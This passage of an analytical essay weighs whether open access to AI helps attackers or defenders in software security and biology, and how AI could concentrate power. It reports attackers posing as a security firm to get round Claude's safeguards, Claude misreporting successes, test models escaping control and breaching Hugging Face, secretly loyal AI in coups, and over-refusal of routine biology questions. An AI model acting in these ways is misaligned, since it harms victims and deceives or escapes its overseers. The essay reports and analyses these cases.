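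The queue then grew. By November Anthropic's public list held 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. Poireault (2026) also covered the analysis in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The number of fixes is very small, though 217 is probably an undercount. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, as Anthropic had warned in May, and only about a fifth of the findings were public.

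Some reports also waste their recipients' time. The maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports on it did not describe security flaws. They took a break from security reports over the summer, and the team that handles flaws for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, did the same from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of this work in the JavaScript world, and that September was the team's busiest month to date despite the break.

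Companies have an easier time fixing flaws when they own the code and have staff to repair it. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool, which runs on a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own programs in three weeks. The open-source maintainers could not keep up, even though people were running one of the best models in the world on their behalf for free. This difference fits Slayton's argument and counts against the expectation that equal tools produce equal protection.

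### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers were using AI before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group got round the safeguards partly by posing as a legitimate security company. Claude was unreliable, however, and reported some successes that had not happened. Anthropic closed the accounts once it noticed the attacks.

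In July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first ransomware attack to run without human direction (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). By November, intruders were letting AI agents handle whole stages of live break-ins, according to researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant. Help Net Security reported that at least one operation no longer needed a person to turn a new software patch into a working attack.

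That last development matters most for the argument about access. A patch reveals where the flaw was, and attackers have long studied patches to attack people who haven't installed them. If AI can do this within hours, installation becomes the slow step that finm warned about, and a hospital that updates its computers once a month is exposed for most of that month. Whenever defenders used AI to find and fix a flaw, attackers with much weaker models would then be able to study the patch and look for ways to attack computers that hadn't yet been updated.

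Finding flaws has also become cheap. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. In ten days it produced 948 working exploits, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts the cost of the run at about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. A well-known hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one exploit of this kind. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the kernel's developers, but anyone with a comparable model could get the same results at a similar price.

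So far, the records show no surge in exploited flaws. The international catalogue gained about 95,000 flaws in 2026 up to mid-November, roughly twice as many as in all of 2025, but only about 200 of them were on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Hackaday reported that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update, up from an average of about 100 a month the year before, and knew of attacks on just one of them. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure the number of victims. A single flaw in popular software can let criminals into thousands of organisations, and the government's list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

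There is much less information about whether people installed the repairs. Developers fixed one severe Linux flaw in mid-October, but two of the largest distributions still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday. In November the American government gave its agencies three days to deal with a login flaw that attackers were already exploiting, but most organisations have nobody to set such a deadline. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has begun offering some customers repairs written by AI before its engineers have finished testing them. Those customers get repairs sooner but risk installing some that don't work.

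The documented campaigns may also misrepresent which models attackers use. Anthropic found the 2025 group because it could see what people were doing with Claude, but no company can watch someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. Published cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals prefer open ones, so the small number of known attacks using open-weight models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

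### The breach at Hugging Face

Zuckerberg cites the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face as evidence for open models. An AI agent system broke into part of the company's network over a weekend and obtained some internal data and credentials. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way "to put them in everyone's hands". Hugging Face's business is built on open models, so Delangue has an interest in promoting them, but he also has first-hand experience of such an attack.

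Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's. The company's staff needed to work out what an intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The analysis also sent no stolen passwords outside the company.

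So an open model did the investigation. Fortune reported that GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face does not name the model behind its alarm system or credit any model with the repairs, which involved closing the original hole, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Hugging Face added that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before they need it.

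Hugging Face at first guessed that its attacker was either a closed model with its safeguards defeated or an open one with none. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later brought in outside advisers to help determine what the models had done. These models were about as closed as models can be, but keeping their weights private did not protect outsiders from them, because OpenAI lost control of its own test.

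The episode also shows that defenders don't always need equal tools. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking but was still good enough to read a log. A closed model might also have worked if Hugging Face had arranged access beforehand. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already offered their most capable hacking models to approved defenders. But a company in the middle of a break-in has no time to apply, and an outside service would still have received the attacker's data.

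### Which claims about access can this evidence test?

The July letter asked for defenders to have models comparable to those of attackers. Mosk's results support giving capable models to defenders, at least to large software makers with staff to act on the findings. They do not show that the weights must be public, since all of those firms used a closed model. The case for public weights rests on benefits a hosted service cannot easily offer, such as privacy and freedom from refusals in an emergency. Hugging Face provides one good example of each.

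Zuckerberg's stronger claim is that systems would become more secure if everyone had the same superintelligence. Nobody has yet observed anything close to this. The first real test will come when attackers can download a model as good as Mythos Preview. If the four-to-seven-month gap AISI measured had held, that would have happened between August and November 2026, too late to affect figures that end in October much. If he is right, the number of zero-days should fall over the following year or two, even though attackers have better tools. If his critics are right, attackers will exploit more of the already public flaws, starting with organisations that are slow to install patches.

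Amodei's doubt about whether broad access necessarily helps defenders more therefore remains reasonable, but the fear that AI would quickly overwhelm computer security has not come true. In 2026, volunteer maintainers and small hospitals lacked enough people to write, test and install repairs, though both sides tend to treat access to a model as the scarce thing. Publishing another model's weights would ease that shortage only if the model could do that work too.

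## Is biology a case where defence cannot keep up?

When volunteer programmers and small hospitals fell behind in 2026, somebody could usually write a software fix within days or weeks, but nobody can produce a defence against a new biological virus that quickly. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei used biology to explain why he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, whereas defence would take years even in the best case.

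### A pathogen copies itself and a vaccine does not

Someone who releases a contagious pathogen needs to succeed only once, because the first people to catch it pass it on. While the outbreak grows, defenders have to notice it and identify the pathogen. They then have to design, test and manufacture a countermeasure and deliver it to billions of people as the pathogen continues to spread.

The covid-19 pandemic showed which of these steps are slow. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna finalised its vaccine design about two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March. In May the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $10 billion, partly so that companies could make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, eleven months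 after the genome was published. By the end of 2021 nearly 60% of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had.

So Amodei is right about the time it takes to protect the whole world, though the first doses came sooner than he implies. Design took only two days of the eleven months, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved almost no time. It might save more with an unfamiliar pathogen. The covid vaccines built on years of research into related viruses, and nobody has made a working HIV vaccine after four decades of trying.

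In 2021 the British government, then chairing the G7 group of rich democracies, launched the 100 Days Mission. Its goal is to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Its supporters want to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance and keep trial sites and factories on standby. Nobody has yet met the target in a pandemic, and the vaccine would still have to be delivered after the 100 days.

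The table shows how much the difference between 100 days and eleven months could matter. It assumes that 100 people have caught a disease when scientists recognise the threat, and that the total then doubles at a steady rate. (The figures are invented, and real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour.)

| Total infections double every | After 100 days | After 330 days |
|---|---|---|
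| 10 days | about 100,000 | everyone the disease can reach |
| 20 days | 3,200 | about 9 million |

Halving the speed of spread helps even if the vaccine takes just as long.

A head start in AI also helps defenders less in biology than in computer security. A software company can fix its own program before an attack, but a health service can't vaccinate everyone against every pathogen an attacker might choose. Unless a defence works against many pathogens, most of the work begins after the attack.

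### When does publishing knowledge help attackers?

The same difference affects what scientists should publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. In their account, attackers benefit more if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders benefit more if they needed the publication to learn of the problem, if many people will work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

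| | Software flaw | Dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| **Would attackers learn of it anyway?** | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Less often, because a scientific discovery is harder to make |
| **Can attackers use it?** | Sometimes with no skill, if someone supplies the code | Only with laboratory skill, materials and time |
| **Is there a good defence?** | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Sometimes a vaccine or drug, sometimes nothing |
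| **Can the defence reach everyone?** | Often through automatic updates | Only if people make, ship and administer it |

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch, but that nobody should assume the same in other fields. They contrasted software with nuclear engineering, where the blueprint of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. They also described how Matt Blaze published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete fix was to replace locks by hand all over the world.

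Their framework covers only security, so research that harms security on balance may still be worth publishing for its medical benefits. They also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

The second row of the table is the one where biology has been safer than software. If AI gives laboratory skill to people who lack it, many more people will enter the Goldilocks zone, including for research that scientists published decades ago.

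### A rich cult and a trained insider

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody. Later analysis showed that the anthrax it had released in Tokyo was a harmless strain. The cult then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

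The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attack succeeded because one person had both the motive and years of professional training, a combination that Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes as rare. Attribution took seven years even though few people could have carried out the attack. Attribution methods have improved since, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks the United States still isn't fully ready to identify the next attacker, according to Homeland Security Newswire's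 *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

Scientists have also argued about whether to publish research on dangerous pathogens. By 2011, two teams had studied how bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. An American advisory board asked them to leave the details out of their papers, and flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year. Supporters of publication said that health officials could watch for the dangerous changes and vaccine makers could prepare. Critics replied that few countries could act on such a warning, while the details would be permanently public. The board reversed its advice in 2012, voting 12 to 6 on the more disputed paper, and both papers appeared.

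No known attack has followed from those papers. This is only weak evidence that future attacks are unlikely, because hardly anyone outside professional laboratories could have used the papers.

### Can AI replace laboratory experience?

AI helps beginners on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Expert results were available for four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not using them to full effect. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

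The results were different for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

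With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At the rates Hong and colleagues actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost every procedure. The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a modest one would fit the data well.

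Many biologists thought the AI had helped so little because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

The models had also given bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the original records suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen suitable materials and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that just 29 had tried a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people who started with a sound plan may have been as high as 41%. Some of the others might have failed even with better advice. But Rodriguez and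 colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Inexperience at the bench may be as much of an obstacle as before, but bad advice is becoming less of one, so the trial is a poor guide to how much newer models would help novices. No one appears to have repeated it with them.

### Many steps, each of which can fail

Sceptics also argue, without relying on any one trial, that building a weapon requires a long series of steps and that failure at any of them stops the project. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%. If AI helps with only some of the steps, the overall chance stays low.

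This is correct but incomplete. Raising two of the seven chances from 50% to 90% brings the total to only about 2.5%. But modest help with every step has a larger effect, since seven chances of 70% give about 8%, ten times the original figure. Someone who can try each 50% step twice has about a 13% chance of finishing. The sceptical case is therefore strongest if AI cannot help with some steps and repeated failure is expensive or likely to attract attention.

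Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest ways to cause harm require only basic laboratory skills. They and several colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but they work for SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and nobody can safely test the claim in public. Their practical conclusion is sensible even if they overstate the danger, because a society shouldn't rely on its enemies lacking laboratory skill.

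### What the newest models add

Developers' own tests suggest that the help is increasing, starting with people who already have money and staff. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It thought the model fell short of a higher threshold, for creating novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

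These are a company's judgements about its own product, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. The judgement about a basic technical background also goes further than the trial, which tested models about a year older. If the June finding is correct, the case of Aum Shinrikyo is less reassuring, because the group had everything except the right expertise.

Developers of closed models can see some of what their customers attempt. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked several scientists whose work could have supported weapons development. Anthropic could not tell whether their research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

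Blocking also hinders honest researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a blog post, describes a test in September that put a routine medical research question to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer, citing biosecurity. Two Chinese open models answered, and a molecular biologist graded their replies at 85%, above the 75% he gave to an older Claude model. This was one question graded by one person, and it is not evidence about weapons. But a refusal protects nobody if an open model will answer the same question just as well. In August, Anthropic had loosened the filters on another model, cutting blocked biology requests by about 85% while still barring work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

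Some biologists worry less about chatbots than about specialised models trained on genetic data. Drew Endy of Stanford told the *New York Times* that chatbots had relatively little net effect on present risk, but that this could change as the specialised models improve (reported by enikos.gr). Researchers have already used such models to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open. Many of these tools also help people develop medicines, so restricting them would slow defenders too.

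Bengio and colleagues do not conclude whether AI favours attack in biology overall. They report that AI models match or beat experts on many relevant tests, but say it is very uncertain how much this raises the real risk, because making weapons still requires equipment, materials and difficult procedures. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up skilled people or enables unskilled ones. Wide access is more dangerous if AI enables unskilled people, because more people could then attempt an attack.

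### Controlling the materials

Zuckerberg exempts biology from his general strategy, and there he would rather control the physical steps than the knowledge. This fits the rest of his case, because a company that sells laboratory supplies has far less power over other people than one that decides who may use AI.

The most developed control of this kind is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier checks whether an order resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Screening allows AI models to remain open, and it places requirements on a limited number of suppliers rather than billions of users. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives called for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, and in the autumn the US government imposed new rules on ordering it. Biosecurity experts gave the rules qualified praise, according to a Science report listed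 by Homeland Security Newswire.

Screening depends on nearly every supplier in the world taking part, and on the software recognising new designs, which AI makes easier to produce. It also can't stop people who already have a pathogen. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, screening would not have prevented them, because he already had access to anthrax through his work.

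### Would a small attack come first?

Scott Alexander, who criticised OpenAI's plans in 2015, is now neutral about open weights and expects a warning before any catastrophe. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, he notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack that would have killed one person would first kill two. He expects governments would then panic and ban open models long before anyone could wipe out a town. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and fail anyway.

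Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the small improvement and the large one. How likely that is depends on how fast AI improves and how often people attempt attacks. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, which would take three years if effectiveness doubled every four months (an invented figure). The chance of at least one attempt in that time would be 95% if attempts averaged one a year, but only about 45% if they averaged one every five years. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well, and he thinks hacking alone will alarm governments enough.

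Contagious diseases are a harder problem for Alexander's argument, because a small change in how easily they spread can greatly change their effects. If each infected person infects an average of 0.9 others, a single case leads to about ten infections in total and the outbreak dies out. If the figure is 1.1, the outbreak can keep growing until something stops it. A small improvement can therefore take an attacker from an unnoticed failure to a pandemic. Alexander's examples, such as anthrax, do not spread from person to person, so his reasoning fits them much better.

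A warning also helps only if governments can act on it. A ban would stop new releases but not remove models people had already downloaded, so the small attack would have to come before anyone published a model capable of supporting the large one. Investigators would have to discover that AI had helped, too.

### Clean air, protective equipment and early detection

The MIT geneticist Kevin Esvelt is among the people most worried about AI helping attackers, and has spent years testing what chatbots will reveal. But he doesn't think defence is hopeless. He and others propose defences that work before anyone knows what the pathogen is, such as better respirators for essential workers, cleaner indoor air, and routine genetic testing of sewage or travellers to find new diseases early.

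These measures avoid the long wait for a vaccine. Contagious diseases are dangerous because an outbreak grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average, but the same threshold helps defenders, because the outbreak dies out if they push the average below one. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others, and masks and cleaner air prevent 60% of those infections. The average falls to 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with 100 people ends after about 500 infections in total. Defenders can therefore succeed without protecting everybody. In this respect defence is easier in biology than in computer security, where an intruder may need only one unrepaired machine.

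Early detection adds to the effect. If infections double every ten days, officials who find the outbreak 30 days sooner face an eighth as many cases. But detection only helps if somebody responds, and during covid many governments hesitated for weeks after the warning was clear.

Clean air and respirators work against airborne diseases, which include the most likely causes of a fast pandemic, but they do much less against contaminated food or water. Respirators protect people only if they fit and governments have bought enough beforehand. Engineers also need better evidence of how much air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce infections in ordinary buildings. Bengio and colleagues expect such measures to reduce biological risks at least partly, whether or not AI is involved.

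Governments have begun to fund defence. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its aims is to use AI to develop vaccines and medicines faster, though trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

A vaccine developed after an attack probably can't keep up with a fast, contagious pathogen, even if it is ready within 100 days. Defences already in place, such as better ventilation, might. But an office landlord who installs better ventilation pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the city, so most landlords will do too little unless governments pay or make it compulsory. Refitting schools, offices and trains would take years. Open models have recently lagged closed ones by months, so this work would have to start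 well before any model gives novices serious help with such an attack.

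## Does access to AI give people power over those who own it?

Defences against a pandemic are slow, which is a strong reason for caution about wide access to AI. Supporters could accept that and still think the risk worth taking if access keeps companies and governments in check, as Zuckerberg expects. Whether it does depends on what access gives people.

### From using a model to training the next one

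"Access to AI" can mean any of four things, and few people have all of them.

| What a person has | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | Getting answers and work from it, within the supplier's rules | Anyone with an account, including a free one |
| The right to modify it | Retraining it, removing its refusals, studying how it works inside | Anyone with the weights, some skill and a suitable computer |
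| Computing power to run many copies | Putting thousands of copies to work at once | Owners of data centres, and whoever can afford to rent them |
| The means to train the next model | Deciding what future models can do and who gets them | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese |

People who download a model's published weights still need a computer that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft on countries' dependence on foreign AI. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary home computer. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent time on somebody else's machines.

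Scott Alexander has become less worried about open models, partly because having the weights does so little to help a would-be rival laboratory. In 2015 he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could be a leading developer. He now writes on Astral Codex Ten that people with open weights "can use it but not improve upon it". That is a little too strong, since people often retrain open models, but hardly any of them can afford to train a successor that keeps up with the leaders. Jeremy Howard had expected people with the weights to pull steadily ahead of everyone else. Alexander is reassured that they can't, because this limits the number of reckless developers, but it is disappointing for anyone who hopes that open weights will balance power.

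Alexander still sees the appeal of open weights. Users can truly own an AI only if they have its weights, and he thinks this could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". But the comparison with yeomen is imperfect, because a yeoman owned the land he farmed, while someone who downloads Kimi K3 usually has to rent the machines to run it.

### A tenfold better tool for everyone

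Suppose a holder's power equals the quality of their tool multiplied by their resources, and a state has a million times the resources of one person.

| | Person's power | State's power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the old tool (quality 1) | 1 | 1 million | 1 to 1 million |
| Everyone has the better tool (quality 10) | 10 | 10 million | 1 to 1 million |

If a better tool makes everyone ten times as capable, including the state, a person is no better able to resist the state than before. But if the harm people can do grows in proportion to their power, someone who could once have injured 10 people could now injure 100.

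The ratio does change if only one side starts with the better tool. If only the state has it, the ratio is 1 to 10 million, and giving the person the same tool brings it back to 1 to 1 million. This is a good reason for people to want access, though they would still have far less power than the state.

A new tool can also change how much resources matter. We can write power as *q* × *R*^*b*, where *q* is the quality of the tool, *R* is resources, and *b* measures how well extra resources turn into extra power. The state in the example is 1,000 times as powerful as the person if *b* is 0.5, and about 63,000 times as powerful if *b* is 0.8. At present, money buys power imperfectly, because the buyer has to find capable people, keep them loyal and manage them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that AI able to replace workers would convert money directly into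 superhuman labour. That would raise *b* and favour whoever is already rich.

For some tasks *b* is close to zero. A patient who gets a correct diagnosis from one copy of a model gains nothing from a thousand more copies. Access should therefore make people more equal in tasks where one good answer is enough, such as tutoring, translation or drafting a routine contract. It should equalise them least in contests such as elections, markets and wars, where a side can always benefit from putting in more effort than its opponent.

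Zuckerberg accepts some of this, since his plan relies on the police and the army having more computing power than the public. Meta will auction computing power beyond what its free versions provide, which he says will direct it to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people can pay. An investment fund that expects to make $1,000 from an hour of computing will outbid a tenant who would use it to save $100 in rent, even if the $100 matters more to the tenant.

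### Who owns the computers

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski take these figures from an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Within the United States, a few companies own most of this computing power. Colossus 2, the largest data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 550,000 AI processors. The European Union hopes to help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 each, which together would have fewer than Colossus 2.

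The cost of catching up keeps rising. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3–5 billion and needs as much electricity as a small city. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and one projection puts it at $1–3 billion by late 2027. In 2026, a country could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions, but the model would be three years out of date.

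The use of open models is less concentrated, though nobody has a full count. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, reported with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that open models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put open models' share of business use at 11% in 2025, down from 19% in 2024. The figures probably differ because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, while large companies tend to sign contracts with one supplier. Both figures predate Kimi K3, and neither includes models that people run on their own computers.

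Zuckerberg himself describes how one owner of computing power could upset the balance he wants. An AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing power. A developer with 1% of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 100%, slightly more than the 99% held by everybody else combined. He proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing a "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

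However, the companies, not their users, would decide how to divide the capacity. Zuckerberg also writes that any laboratory that doesn't put substantial computing power into self-improvement will fall behind. Each company would therefore be under pressure to take capacity from its users whenever a rival did the same, and the balance would last only as long as all of them resisted.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

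People can limit the powerful without matching their resources, because the powerful need people's cooperation. A coup, for example, usually depends on many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a general needs 20 commanders and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33%. (Real officers watch one another, so a coup that seems to be succeeding can gather support quickly.)

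In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass an army's security tests and later obey him.
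- A few people could keep the strongest AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

Wide access helps most against a group that keeps the strongest AI to itself. If rival companies, the legislature and other parts of government have equally good systems, they are more likely to notice a plot and be able to resist it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing the strongest systems with several independent bodies, which is much narrower than giving everyone access. Wide access offers much less protection against an army of obedient machines, because citizens with their own AI still can't make those machines refuse an order. Outsiders could look for secret loyalties in a military model if they had its weights, but armies are unlikely to publish the weights.

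### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose their influence without anybody seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century. Governments need workers to pay tax, officials to carry out decisions, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Andreski made a similar argument about armies, and Kulveit and colleagues extend it to the whole of society. If AI can do all this work, companies and governments lose one of their main reasons to keep people prosperous, educated and reasonably content.

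Equal access to AI does not prevent it from replacing people, and may speed this up. Suppose every company in an industry can use the same AI, and it does a job for half a worker's wage. A company that keeps its staff has higher costs than rivals that switch to AI, so it loses customers until it switches too or closes. A government that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind a rival that doesn't. Zuckerberg relies on competition among equally equipped people to keep power balanced, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such competition between companies and states pushes people aside.

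Kulveit and colleagues think the result might look like success for a while, because output would grow, crime might fall, and people might live well on investments or government payments even as they had less and less say. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities. Politics might not correct the problem, because companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the profits on lobbying and persuasion.

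*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters because a gradual loss gives people time to respond. Voters who lose their jobs could still elect governments that tax AI companies heavily or slow them down. The pressure from rival states that Kulveit and colleagues describe could discourage such measures, but they show only that people could fail to act in time and don't estimate how likely this is.

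Zuckerberg expects people to remain useful. He argues that computing power will always be finite, so its owners will use it for valuable inventions instead of for jobs that people can already do. Scarcity could keep people in work, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. If AI can do an hour's worth of accounting for $5, employers have little reason to pay an accountant more than $5 for it. Wages would stay high only if demand for computing power kept AI expensive, or if customers specifically wanted a human.

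### Would governments that live on AI neglect their people?

Drago and Laine compare a future economy run by AI to countries that depend on oil. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has a financial reason to build schools and courts, because educated people with secure property earn more, but a government funded by oil has less reason to build them. Countries that depend on oil tend to do badly, which economists call the resource curse. The "intelligence curse" is the same problem with AI in place of oil. Once the powerful get their income from machines, they no longer profit from investing in people.

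Oil countries differ greatly, though. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to spend on welfare based on what threatens their hold on power. Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion and needed popular support. If machines run by AI can put down any rebellion, a ruler loses the motive that helped ordinary Omanis.

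Researchers also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on natural resources did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took control of revenues that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends a great deal on who collects the revenue.

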